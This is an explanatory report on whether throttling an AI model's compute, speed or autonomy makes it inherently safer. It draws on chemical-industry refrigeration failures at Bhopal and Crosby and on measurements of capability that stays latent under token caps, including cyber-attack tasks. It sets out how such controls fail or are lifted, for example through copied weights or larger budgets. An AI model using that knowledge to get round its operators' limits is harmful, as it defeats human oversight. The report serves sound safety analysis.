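# Latent capability and reversibility in throttled AI systems

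## What is a throttled AI system, and what does "inherently safer" mean?

A throttled AI system is a trained AI model whose operators limit how much computing it may use, how fast it may work or how much it may do without a person's approval, without changing the model itself. Operators set such limits to save money as well as to reduce risk. Whether a limit makes a dangerous model inherently safer, or only adds a removable safeguard, depends on what the limit acts on and what "inherently safer" means. Chemical engineers have used that term, and disputed its exact scope, since the 1970s.

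Suppose a company sells one language model as two services, and its servers load the same file for both. In the cheap service, the model may read and write 20,000 tokens per task (a token is a word-piece, so roughly 15,000 English words), and a person has to approve every action before it happens. In the expensive service, the model may use five million tokens, run programs, search the web and send messages without asking anybody. A customer who tried both would probably take them for different products, because the cheap one can tidy a spreadsheet while the expensive one might build and test a piece of software overnight.

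### The model and what surrounds it

That file holds the weights, the numbers set during training that encode what a model has learned, so copying the weights copies the model. Some developers publish their weights, and the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a model "open-weight" when anyone can download its parameters from the internet.

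Inference is running a trained model to produce output. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires another round of calculation with the weights. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write on one task, so it also limits how much computation the model can use.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds in its glossary that an agent works with little to no human oversight, a condition that would exclude the cheap service above. The broader definition covers both services, so it is more useful for comparing them.

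An agent needs software around the model, called a scaffold, in order to act. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the scaffold's parts: a system prompt, which is fixed text placed before every call to the model; code that reads the model's tool requests and passes them to the file system or the program that runs code; and code that turns the model's reply into an answer in the right format. A developer can rewrite all of this in an afternoon without changing the weights.

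### Three throttles and where they sit

A budget throttle caps the tokens that a model may spend on a task. It usually sits in the serving software, which receives requests and runs the model on chips. But the scaffold also affects the bill, because it determines how often the agent calls the model and what the model has to read each time. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped to report a difficulty and then carried on. On two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze, this arrangement used more tokens (weighted by cost) than the plain one in every comparison, with the same model and reasoning-effort setting. On ARC-AGI-3, the scaffolds with higher mean costs also had higher mean scores. The paper does not claim that the extra spending caused the better scores, since an agent that gets further in a game has more left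 to do and so spends more. Even without that causal claim, the results show that an operator who turns down the effort setting but leaves the scaffold unrestricted has not fixed the budget.

A speed throttle limits how much a model produces per second, or how many copies of it run at once. The model may still do all the work a task needs, but it takes longer. At one token per second, the five million tokens of the expensive service would take 58 days. The limit can be a cap on the rate of requests in the serving software, or it can come from the hardware supply, since a company with few chips cannot run a large model quickly whatever its settings.

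An autonomy throttle limits what an agent may do without a person. Part of the throttle is the scaffold, which controls what tools the agent can use, and part is a person who approves or rejects its actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. In its example, a developer sets an agent to each of five levels of autonomy in turn, while the model, tools, computer and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an agent gains autonomy only when outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker, so an autonomy throttle depends largely on a person's attention.

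*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns the same distinction into two scales for organisations that use agents. One scale grades what an agent can do, and the other grades the autonomy the organisation allows it. A high capability grade informs the decision on autonomy but does not settle it. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A published autonomy score may therefore reveal little about how tightly the agent is restricted.

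### Latent capability

Latent capability is what a model could do with its limits lifted but does not do under them. To test for it, evaluators raise the budget, connect the tools and drop the approvals, without changing the weights, and see whether the model now completes the task. If it does, the capability was latent. If no budget or scaffold is enough and only further training would help, the model did not have the capability. An observer who sees only throttled runs cannot distinguish these cases. For example, a weak model and a strong model on a small budget may both fail at a two-day programming job, and the observer could not tell from the failures which would succeed with the cap removed.

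The line is not perfectly sharp, because a scaffold can supply things the weights lack, such as a database of chemical compounds. Some of the capability that appears to have been released then comes from the database.

Safety results need the same care as capability results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) argues that safety properties may not carry over from one deployment configuration to another. It reviews a study in which Yin and colleagues ran agents through 750 embodied tasks and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. If that holds generally, good behaviour in the cheap service is poor evidence of good behaviour in the expensive one, even though both use the same weights.

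Refusals and content filters also restrict a model, but they are not throttles. A refusal is a response trained into the weights, such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent. A content filter is a separate component that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Both target particular subjects, whereas a cap of 20,000 tokens applies to any subject and cuts short a long novel as well as a long cyberattack. If someone copies the weights, the copy keeps the refusals but not the filters or throttles, which run on the operator's servers.

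### What chemical engineers mean by "inherently safer"

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries, gave a lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) recounts that he asked why plants kept such large stocks of flammable and toxic material, and whether they needed such high temperatures and pressures. The usual practice was to accept a hazard and add equipment to control it. Kletz wanted designers to try to remove the hazard first.

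In process safety, a hazard is a property of a material or the conditions of its use, such as the toxicity of chlorine, and it exists whether or not an accident happens. Under the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, an inherently safer technology must reduce or eliminate hazards "permanently and inseparably". Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer, gave a more practical test in the trade magazine CEP (2012): the reduction must be so basic to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process.

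The term is also comparative: a process is inherently safer than another with respect to a named hazard and for a named group of people. The Center for Chemical Process Safety gives the example of a plant that can receive a toxic gas in ten one-ton cylinders or in one ten-ton truck. For people who live a few miles away, the cylinders are inherently safer because the largest possible leak is smaller. The operators would say the truck is inherently safer because they would have to connect and disconnect it only once, instead of doing so for ten cylinders.

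Engineers now group Kletz's ideas under four verbs: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. Hendershot (2004) gives examples of the first three in *Inherently Safer Design*.

- **Minimize:** A European company that used phosgene, a toxic gas, had to store many tons of it. It developed a continuous process that made phosgene on demand and fed it straight to the consuming process, with no storage in between.
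- **Substitute:** Most makers of acrylate esters gave up a process that used acetylene, carbon monoxide and nickel carbonyl, and now oxidise propylene instead. The new process still has a fire hazard, but a far shorter list of poisons.
- **Moderate:** One plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28 per cent solution in water. After a leak, the hazardous cloud would travel a shorter distance downwind, by a factor of up to ten.
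- **Simplify:** Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, suggests translucent plastic tanks for nonflammable liquids. The operator can see the level and does not depend on a gauge that may be out of order.

Kletz called moderating "attenuation", meaning the use of a hazardous material in a less hazardous form. In *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, Ellis gives the two words as alternatives and also applies them to milder processing conditions.

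### The ranking of safeguards

No design removes every hazard, so engineers also need ways to control the ones that remain. They rank all the options in four levels: inherent, passive, active and procedural. Hendershot explains the levels with a lawn mower. A string trimmer is the inherent solution because it has no sharp blade. A metal deck over a rotating blade is passive. The blade is still there, but the deck keeps hands and feet away from it just by being there. A switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go of the handle is active. Training the user to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural.

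Under US federal law, in the eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) as they stood in June 2026, a passive measure works without human, mechanical or other energy input, such as a dike or a blast wall. An active measure, such as an alarm, relies on mechanical or other energy input to detect and respond to a problem.

Hendershot writes that the order of the levels is usually, but not always, also their order of reliability. *Inherently Safer Design* (Skinner, 2018), by an engineer at BP, ranks procedural controls lowest. Kletz was strict about which measures counted as inherent. Fire insulation is passive because nobody needs to switch it on, but Kletz denied that it was inherent, since it can fall off or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. His inherently safer alternative was a material that does not burn.

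Some designs are hard to classify. For example, engineers disagree about a reactor vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction. Some call it inherently safer, while others call it passive because the high pressure can still occur. Hendershot says in CEP that the name hardly matters if the design is appropriate. That is sensible advice for a steel vessel, because its strength doesn't depend on its label. The classification matters more in practice for a throttle, because operators can use it to identify what to guard against. A wall fails when it breaks or somebody removes it. An alarm can also fail when the power goes out, and a procedure can fail when a tired person skips a step.

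### Earlier uses in machine learning

Researchers have applied these ideas to machine learning before, mostly to address other hazards. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) borrowed the idea of inherently safe design from general engineering, where it means excluding a hazard instead of controlling it. Their example is an airship without hydrogen. They were concerned that a model could learn patterns that hold in the training data but fail in use, and they proposed to exclude this hazard by choosing interpretable models and dropping input features that do not cause the outcome. They did not count explaining an opaque model after the fact as inherently safe design, since the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make its predictions.

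Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, went back to the chemical plant. They define an inherent hazard as one that a system characteristically poses, as hazardous materials do in a plant, and they write risk as a notional product:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Less dangerous chemicals reduce the hazard, a site far from towns reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. The same paper recommends the principle of least privilege, an older name for an autonomy throttle, under which an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), design that removes hazards still gets too little attention in AI research and development.

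### Why a throttle is hard to classify

Among Kletz's principles, a throttle most resembles attenuation, because the operator keeps the powerful model but uses it under milder conditions, with fewer tokens, less speed or fewer permissions. Attenuation belongs to the inherent level, the top of the ranking, so on this reading a throttled model would be inherently safer than the same model at full power. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly count driving slower as reducing the hazard itself, even though the car keeps the same engine.

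Diluted ammonia stays diluted without anyone maintaining it, but a token cap holds only while the serving software counts tokens and stops the model at the limit. That makes the cap close to the federal definition of an active measure. Requiring a person to approve each action is a procedural measure, and it works only if the person reads what they approve. A speed limit caused by a shortage of chips is closer to passive, because the shortage persists without software or vigilance, at least until the operator buys or rents more chips. One model can be under all three limits, each at a different level of the ranking.

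Whether a throttled system is inherently safer also depends heavily on the hazard, which the comparative definition requires us to name. A throttle may well reduce the harm that the cheap service could do as currently configured, but it does not change the hazard of what the weights would make possible for anyone who ran them without limits.

Chemical engineering definitions have a similar problem. The National Research Council and CEP both list refrigeration alongside dilution as a way to moderate a hazard, but a refrigerated tank stays cold only while the refrigeration works.

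## What did the chemical industry learn about hazards held down by refrigeration?

Engineers refrigerate dangerous materials for two reasons. Some materials are gases at room temperature, and cold keeps them liquid without pressure. Others are unstable, and cold slows reactions that would otherwise heat them until they catch fire or burst their containers. *Guidelines for Inherently Safer Chemical Processes* (2020), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, classifies refrigeration as moderation, but the two uses fail very differently when the refrigeration stops.

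### Cold in place of pressure

Ammonia boils at −33 °C and chlorine at −34 °C, so either one must be kept under pressure to stay liquid at room temperature. In an ammonia tank at 20 °C, the pressure is about 7.5 bar above atmospheric. The alternative is to chill the liquid to its boiling point, where it stays liquid at atmospheric pressure.

The difference matters when the tank leaks. Liquid under pressure escapes fast, and once outside it is far above its boiling point, so part of it turns to vapour at once, which engineers call flashing. HSE (2002), a research report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a jet from such a vessel in which a fraction of the liquid flashes and the rest vaporises within two or three metres. Almost no liquid reaches the ground, where a dike could hold it.

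The heat for flashing comes from the liquid itself, which makes the fraction easy to estimate:

Fraction flashed ≈ specific heat × (storage temperature − boiling point) / heat of vaporisation

For ammonia stored at 20 °C, this gives about 4.7 × 53 / 1,370, or 18 per cent. For ammonia stored at its boiling point, the temperature difference is zero, so nothing flashes. *Discharge Rate Calculation Methods* (Ramskill, 1986) therefore groups gases kept liquid by refrigeration with ordinary liquids at ambient pressure, and treats leaks of both as non-flashing flow.

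The refrigerated tank also leaks more slowly. If friction is ignored, liquid ammonia leaves the pressurised tank at about 50 metres per second. In the refrigerated tank, only the weight of the liquid pushes it out, so it leaves a hole ten metres below the surface at about 14 metres per second. Crawley's *Design for Safe Operation and Safe Operation Techniques*, teaching notes for the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), uses refrigerated storage as an example of attenuation because the material leaks more slowly and is less likely to vaporise.

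Cold ammonia is still poisonous, and a spilled pool of it still evaporates as the ground warms it. If the refrigeration fails while the tank is intact, heat seeps in through the insulation, the liquid begins to boil, and the pressure rises until somebody restores the cooling or a relief valve opens. This is serious, but all the heat comes from outside the tank, so the insulation and the weather determine how fast it happens.

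### How a cold material heats itself

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a toxic liquid that pesticide makers use as an intermediate. It boils at 39 °C, so it is liquid at room temperature, but according to the National Research Council, operators keep it between −10 °C and 0 °C. They do this to limit its vapour pressure and to prevent it from polymerising, a reaction in which MIC molecules join together and release heat.

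Organic peroxides are a purer case. Their molecules contain a bond between two oxygen atoms that breaks easily. Plastics makers buy them for that property, because the fragments start the reactions that build polymers. The peroxides decompose all the time, at a rate that depends on their temperature, and this releases heat.

Chemists describe the effect of temperature on a reaction with the Arrhenius formula:

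k = A × exp(−E / RT)

Here k is the rate constant, which sets the speed of the reaction for a given amount of material, and A is a constant for that reaction. E is the activation energy, the energy molecules need to react. R is the gas constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. Because T is in the exponent, a small change in temperature has a large effect on k.

A common illustration is a reaction whose rate doubles with every 10 °C, so warming the material from 0 to 20 °C quadruples the rate. The doubling is approximate. With an activation energy of 45 kilojoules per mole, the Arrhenius equation gives a factor of 2.0 between 0 and 10 °C and 1.9 between 10 and 20 °C. Many decomposition reactions have higher activation energies, so their rates rise more steeply with temperature.

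Cooling does not keep pace as the material warms, because each extra degree adds more heat production than the last but only about the same amount of heat loss. A container loses heat to the surrounding air roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between them. The table shows this for an imaginary store of unstable material that produces 1 kilowatt of heat at 0 °C. Its heat production doubles every 10 °C, and the containers lose 0.2 kilowatts for each degree they are warmer than the air.

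| Temperature of the material | Heat production | Heat loss to air at −10 °C | Heat loss to air at 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1 kW | 2 kW | none (the air adds 2 kW) |
| 10 °C | 2 kW | 4 kW | 0 kW |
| 20 °C | 4 kW | 6 kW | 2 kW |
| 30 °C | 8 kW | 8 kW | 4 kW |
| 40 °C | 16 kW | 10 kW | 6 kW |

With the air at −10 °C, the material settles at about −7 °C, where it produces heat as fast as it loses it. If something warms it to 20 °C, it loses heat faster than it produces it and cools down again. Production and loss are also equal at 30 °C, but this balance is unstable. At 31 °C, production exceeds loss, so the material warms, which raises production further and leads to a thermal runaway.

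With the air at 10 °C, the material cannot reach thermal balance at any temperature, so its temperature will run away from any starting point, even without a spark or mistake. In this example, the threshold is an air temperature of about 1 °C. A store at 0 °C would remain stable indefinitely, while one at 2 °C would eventually be lost, although their thermometer readings would be similar for some time.

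For real products, engineers measure this threshold as the self-accelerating decomposition temperature (SADT). *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), defines the SADT as the lowest temperature at which a peroxide in its transport packaging shows self-accelerating decomposition within one week. The packaging matters because the peroxide produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through the surface. A container twice as wide, deep and tall holds eight times as much material but has only four times the surface, so the same peroxide has a lower SADT in a big drum than in a small one.

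When refrigeration fails, the runaway reaction usually comes after a delay, because the material has to warm up and then heat itself. The delay shrinks as the temperature rises further above the self-accelerating decomposition temperature (SADT). Refrigeration also preserves the hazard, because a peroxide at −20 °C decomposes so slowly that it still holds nearly all its original energy after months in storage.

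### Bhopal, 1984

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticides at a plant in Bhopal and kept a large stock of methyl isocyanate (MIC) there. On the night of 2 December 1984 the plant was not making MIC, but the storage tank held about 40 tonnes of it. The tank had a design temperature of 0 °C, but its refrigeration system was not running, and HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* records that the tank was warmer than its design allowed.

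Water then entered the tank. MIC reacts with water to form methylamine and carbon dioxide, and the reaction gives off heat. The National Research Council writes that without refrigeration to slow the reaction, the temperature and pressure rose rapidly. The heat then started the MIC polymerising, which produced more heat.

At 11 pm an operator noticed that the pressure was above normal, though still within the tank's working range. By 12:15 am it was climbing fast. The operator went out to the tank, heard rumbling, and felt heat coming from it. A relief valve opened, and a cloud of MIC drifted over the nearby houses. Many people ran out of their homes into the cloud.

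The plant had other equipment for such a release, but none of it was ready. A scrubber should have neutralised the vapour with caustic, but operators could not get it working. The flare that should have burned what was left had been out of service for about three months. A water curtain meant to knock down escaping gas could only reach clouds near the ground.

IChemE's incident summary, *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway*, reports that when staff took the tank's refrigeration out of service, they also disconnected its high-temperature alarm. The summary gives no reason. An alarm set for a cold tank would presumably have sounded continuously in a warm one, so disconnecting it may have seemed like tidying up. The same decision therefore made the tank more likely to overheat and removed the alarm meant to warn staff if it did.

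The sources disagree on several points:

- **Date:** HSE and IChemE date the accident to 3 December and the National Research Council to 2 December. This is only a matter of midnight, since the trouble began before it and the main release came after.
- **Refrigeration:** HSE describes the system as decommissioned, while the National Research Council reports that it had gone to another area of the plant. On either account the tank lost its cooling by a decision, and not by a breakdown.
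- **Deaths:** IChemE gives an official toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000. HSE puts the deaths within a short period at about 2,000, and the National Research Council puts immediate deaths at close to 3,800. Nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town beside the plant, and survivors went on dying of the effects for years, so the figures partly count different things.
- **Water:** IChemE leaves the cause open, as an isolation error or sabotage. HSE calls the exact point of entry uncertain and suggests that poor modification or maintenance practices may have contributed.

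However the water got in, it met a large stock of warm MIC, so the dispute over its source matters more for assigning blame than for the lesson about cooling. Refrigeration would not have kept the water out, and cold MIC still reacts with water. But by the doubling rule above, the reaction would have started four times as fast at 20 °C as at 0 °C, and a working system would also have removed some of the heat. How far this would have protected the town depends on how much water entered. The safest reading is that refrigeration would have given the plant more time, possibly a lot more, to bring its other defences into service.

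HSE also notes that engineers generally understood runaway reactions in reactors, where they expected reactions to happen, but had done little research on runaways in storage tanks.

### Crosby, 2017

At Bhopal, people had switched the safeguards off or let them decay. Arkema's organic peroxide plant in Crosby, Texas, is a better test of refrigeration because its staff took cooling seriously and still lost it.

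Arkema kept the site's seven cold warehouses between −29 and −18 °C. They held about 367,000 pounds (166 tonnes) of peroxides, in 11 products with self-accelerating decomposition temperatures (SADTs) from −5 to 45 °C. Without refrigeration, some of these products would soon have decomposed in the late-August Texas heat.

Arkema had planned several backups for a loss of cooling. Every warehouse had at least two refrigeration systems, one of them a spare. If the mains failed, diesel generators would start automatically. If those failed, workers could connect hoses and inject liquid nitrogen, which needs no electricity, from a tank that held up to 40,000 pounds of it. As a last resort, they could load the peroxides into refrigerated truck trailers, each with its own engine and enough fuel for more than a week.

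On Thursday 24 August, the day before Hurricane Harvey was due to make landfall, managers expected 10 to 15 inches of rain at the site. Staff thought that even 40 inches would put only one or two feet of water on the ground, not enough to affect the safety systems. On Friday the plant halted production, topped up the diesel and nitrogen, and left a crew of 12 on site. The site's gauge eventually recorded a little over 39 inches, and the water rose to more than five feet in places. Over the next three days, according to CSB, the same flood reached each safeguard in turn.

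| Time | What the flood did |
|---|---|
| Sunday 27 August, early afternoon | The crew had cut power to three warehouses before water reached their electrical equipment, and moved the peroxides out |
| Sunday, 2 pm | Parts of the site stood under four feet of water |
| Sunday | The nitrogen connections began to go under, and a supervisor added a foot of pipe to raise them |
| Sunday night | Six of the seven warehouses had no power |
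| Monday 28 August, about 2 am | The main transformers failed and two backup generators started; the water soon stopped one of them |
| Monday, about 5 am | The crew shut down the last generator before the water reached it |
| Monday morning | Water covered the extended nitrogen pipe; forklifts and trucks began to fail |
| Monday, about midnight | The crew finished carrying some 2,160 containers by hand, by torchlight, into the last trailer |

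By then more than 350,000 pounds of peroxide sat in nine of Arkema's eleven trailers. The other two were empty, and water had filled their fuel tanks. Six of the loaded trailers stood on higher ground. The other three, which held more than 4,000 containers, were stuck in the flood because the trucks meant to move them no longer ran.

Arkema's corporate staff worked out that if a trailer lost its cooling, the contents would reach their self-accelerating decomposition temperature (SADT) within a few days and burn. Emergency services evacuated the crew by boat on Tuesday and moved about 205 residents out of the area within 1.5 miles of the plant. Just before midnight on Wednesday, two police officers drove into a white cloud on the highway beside the site. One trailer burned that night and two more on Friday. On Sunday 3 September, responders deliberately burned the remaining six because nobody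 could safely go in to check their refrigeration, which was probably still working. Twenty-one people sought medical attention, and residents could not go home for a week.

When the cooling failed, Arkema also lacked reliable information about the peroxide. Six of the nine trailers could transmit their temperature, but the three in the flood could not. The readings that Arkema did receive were of the air inside a trailer, not the peroxide. The crew had also loaded the trailers in such a hurry that Arkema was unsure which product was in which, so it could only estimate each trailer's SADT. When the officers reported the white cloud, the available readings showed no rise in temperature, and two firefighters who went to look saw no sign of decomposition. Officials decided that the cloud was probably weather and reopened the highway at 12:30 am, and more officers drove into the smoke.

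CSB concluded that flooding was a "common mode of failure", a single cause that defeats several safeguards. It is easy to miss such a cause by counting safeguards without checking what each one depends on. Suppose four safeguards each fail one time in a hundred when needed. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in a hundred million. But that calculation does not apply if a flood with a 1 in 500 chance each year can put all four under water. At Crosby, the generators, the nitrogen system and the refrigerated trailers used different technology, but the floodwater that cut off the mains power also compromised all three.

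Maps from 2007 showed the whole site in a floodplain, and Arkema's insurer pointed this out in a September 2016 report. Apart from one former manager, the Crosby staff appeared not to know. They relied on memory, and long-serving employees could not recall more than two feet of water. But Harvey's flood exceeded the 500-year level, and CSB judged that the existing safeguards would apparently have withstood a 100-year flood. It also found the industry's guidance too generic, or not cautious enough, to have prevented the accident. It advised other plants to make sure that independent protection remains if floodwater reaches the site.

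Moving the peroxides away beforehand would have been the surest precaution. But hazardous cargo needs specially licensed drivers, and CSB thought the arrangements could have taken days or weeks, so the decision would have had to come before anyone on site thought it necessary.

### What the cooling equipment adds

Refrigeration also adds machinery with its own hazards. *Pressure Relief Systems*, a chapter of design guidance for chemical plants, notes that a power failure stops every motor-driven pump, compressor and air cooler it reaches, and that the effects can cascade through the plant. It recommends that designers consider the loss of a single machine, one substation and the whole site as separate cases, and it lists loss of cooling among the causes of runaway reactions. A relief valve is a poor substitute for cooling because no general rule determines how large it must be. To size one,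 the designer has to know the reaction's heat, products and speed, in normal operation and in an upset.

Kletz warned, "Compressors are often sources of leak." He was writing about gas production, where he preferred to generate a gas under pressure instead of compressing it afterwards, but the warning also applies to cold storage because most refrigeration plants are built around a compressor. It applies especially when the plant cools a tank by drawing off the vapour, compressing it and returning it as liquid. The compressor, its seals and its pipework then all contain the hazardous material, so the equipment that makes a large leak less severe also adds places where a small leak can start.

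If an operator closes the valves on the cold side of a heat exchanger while the hot side keeps flowing, the trapped liquid warms and expands in a closed space. *Pressure Relief Systems* identifies cryogenic equipment, which runs at very low temperatures, as especially vulnerable to this. The insulation on a cold vessel may not protect it in a fire, so engineers calculating the heat from a fire treat the vessel as bare unless its insulation also meets fire-protection requirements.

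Safety also depends on people. Crawley calls reliable temperature control fundamental to the safety of reactions that give out heat, and recommends oversized heat exchangers and pumps to allow for fouling and wear. But he warns that procedures degrade with time, and that this is hard to measure without an audit. It is harder to test whether the next manager will remember why a compressor must start than to test the compressor itself.

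Hot equipment can sometimes be cooled passively, so that no compressor or manager has to keep the cooling going. Kletz describes water-cooled nuclear reactors in which a better layout lets warm water rise and cold water sink without pumps. This flow can remove about 25 per cent of the heat produced at full operation, which is more than enough after a shutdown, when radioactive decay produces only about 6 per cent. Similarly, an air cooler that loses its fan keeps an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of its capacity. Small design changes can stop the natural flow. Kletz mentions a plant that copied an older one but set the floors ten feet apart instead of eight, which was just enough to stop it.

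However, natural circulation cannot keep something colder than its surroundings. Heat flows unaided only from warm to cold, so a tank at 0 °C in a warm climate always gains heat, and removing that heat takes energy. Thick insulation slows the gain and a stock of liquid nitrogen offsets it for a while, but operators still have to restore the refrigeration before the tank gets too warm.

The remaining factor is the amount of material in storage. Kletz observed that companies keep many hazardous intermediates for convenience rather than out of necessity, and that after Bhopal many companies drastically cut their stocks of methyl isocyanate (MIC). IChemE describes a route to carbaryl, the insecticide made at Bhopal, that uses the same raw materials in a different order and never produces MIC, though it costs more to run. Peroxide makers have no such alternative because customers buy peroxides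 for their instability, but the makers can still choose how much to keep in one place.

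## How much capability does a smaller compute budget hold back?

Nobody has a formula that predicts how much capability a smaller token budget holds back. Researchers have to run a model on larger and larger budgets and record what it achieves at each one. By contrast, an engineer who knows a peroxide's activation energy can calculate how much ten degrees of cooling will slow its decomposition.

### Capability as a curve

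These tests produce a curve of score against budget. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, writes the curve as s(x), the score an agent reaches after using x, where x can be tokens, money or time. If the curve flattens early, a single score at a reasonable budget describes the model well enough. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the model could have scored higher with a larger budget, but the test doesn't show by how much.

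*Think More or Read More?* (2026) splits the score under a cap into two parts:

Accuracy with a cap of g tokens = p_max × φ(g)

Here p_max is the accuracy the model would reach with no token limit, and φ(g) is the fraction of p_max it reaches within g tokens. A cap of g tokens therefore holds back a fraction 1 − φ(g) of p_max. For example, if a model could solve 80 per cent of a set of problems with no limit but solves 20 per cent under its cap, φ is 0.25, and three quarters of its capability on those problems is latent.

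The paper assumes that φ never falls as the cap rises, because a model with a higher cap can always give the same short answer it would have given under a lower one. But real agents do not always stop when they should. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that using more tokens did not reliably make coding agents more accurate. It cites other research in which longer reasoning amplified distractions or became repetitive.

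### What extra tokens buy

An agent can spend extra tokens on one longer attempt, which lets it take more steps, recover from mistakes and use what it learned early on to solve later problems. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so long attempts usually depend on compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary the model wrote.

The agent can also make several shorter attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

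1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts succeed at least once 40 per cent of the time, and fifty attempts 92 per cent of the time. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that repeated sampling could beat an agent using the same model at the same cost. Repetition doesn't help if the chance of success is zero, though, and someone still has to identify the successful attempt. The tests that programmers use for this have no equivalent for essays.

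Checking also improves a single attempt. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of using the same token budget on 15 hard programming tasks, all with Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, the model solved 60 per cent of the tasks by reasoning alone and 58 per cent by revising its answer after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, the figures were 73 and 93 per cent, and with 20,000, revising after feedback solved at least 97.8 per cent. Each task is worth almost seven points, so the small differences mean little, but the gap at 5,000 tokens is too large to dismiss for that reason.

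Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, followed four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. They measured performance with Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of ten out of eleven. They proved that independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents improved faster than this at first and more slowly later, but were still improving at the end. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355 points.

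A cap on each session may hold back little from a user who can open unlimited sessions, as long as each session is long enough for the task. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task falls within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. Many attempts that stop short of that range cannot replace one that reaches it. Performance on a whole benchmark appears to rise smoothly with the token budget because it averages many tasks, and performance on each task rises at a different budget.

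### The AI Security Institute's experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has made some of the most extensive measurements of these curves. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran five benchmarks on six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. They added earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different group of models.

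On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold and had ten runs at each task. In five runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the scaffold compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million, with caps of 50 million and 100 million for the cybersecurity tests.

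The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, so they could get the whole curve from one long run. METR cautions that this is not quite the same as doing separate runs with different budgets. An agent told that its budget is small may plan accordingly, just as a person works differently with a day for a job than with a week. A throttled agent could therefore do somewhat better than the early part of a long run suggests.

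The table shows how much the average score rose when McFadyen and colleagues exceeded the budgets that other evaluators typically use. Where those budgets vary, the table uses the largest.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
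| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) starts with smaller budgets and reports a gain of about 25 per cent on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Smaller budgets matter more for throttling, since an operator who wants to restrict a model would be unlikely to choose a cap of 16 million tokens.

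McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts already did better at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did better only at 23 to 30 million tokens, because each attempt needs a lot of work before it makes progress.

### Cyberattacks under a cap

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are self-contained puzzles in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average and always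 less than $60, so the price would deter few people who could lift the cap.

AISI also reports the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it can complete at a given success rate. For the best models, the horizon at 80 per cent success rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

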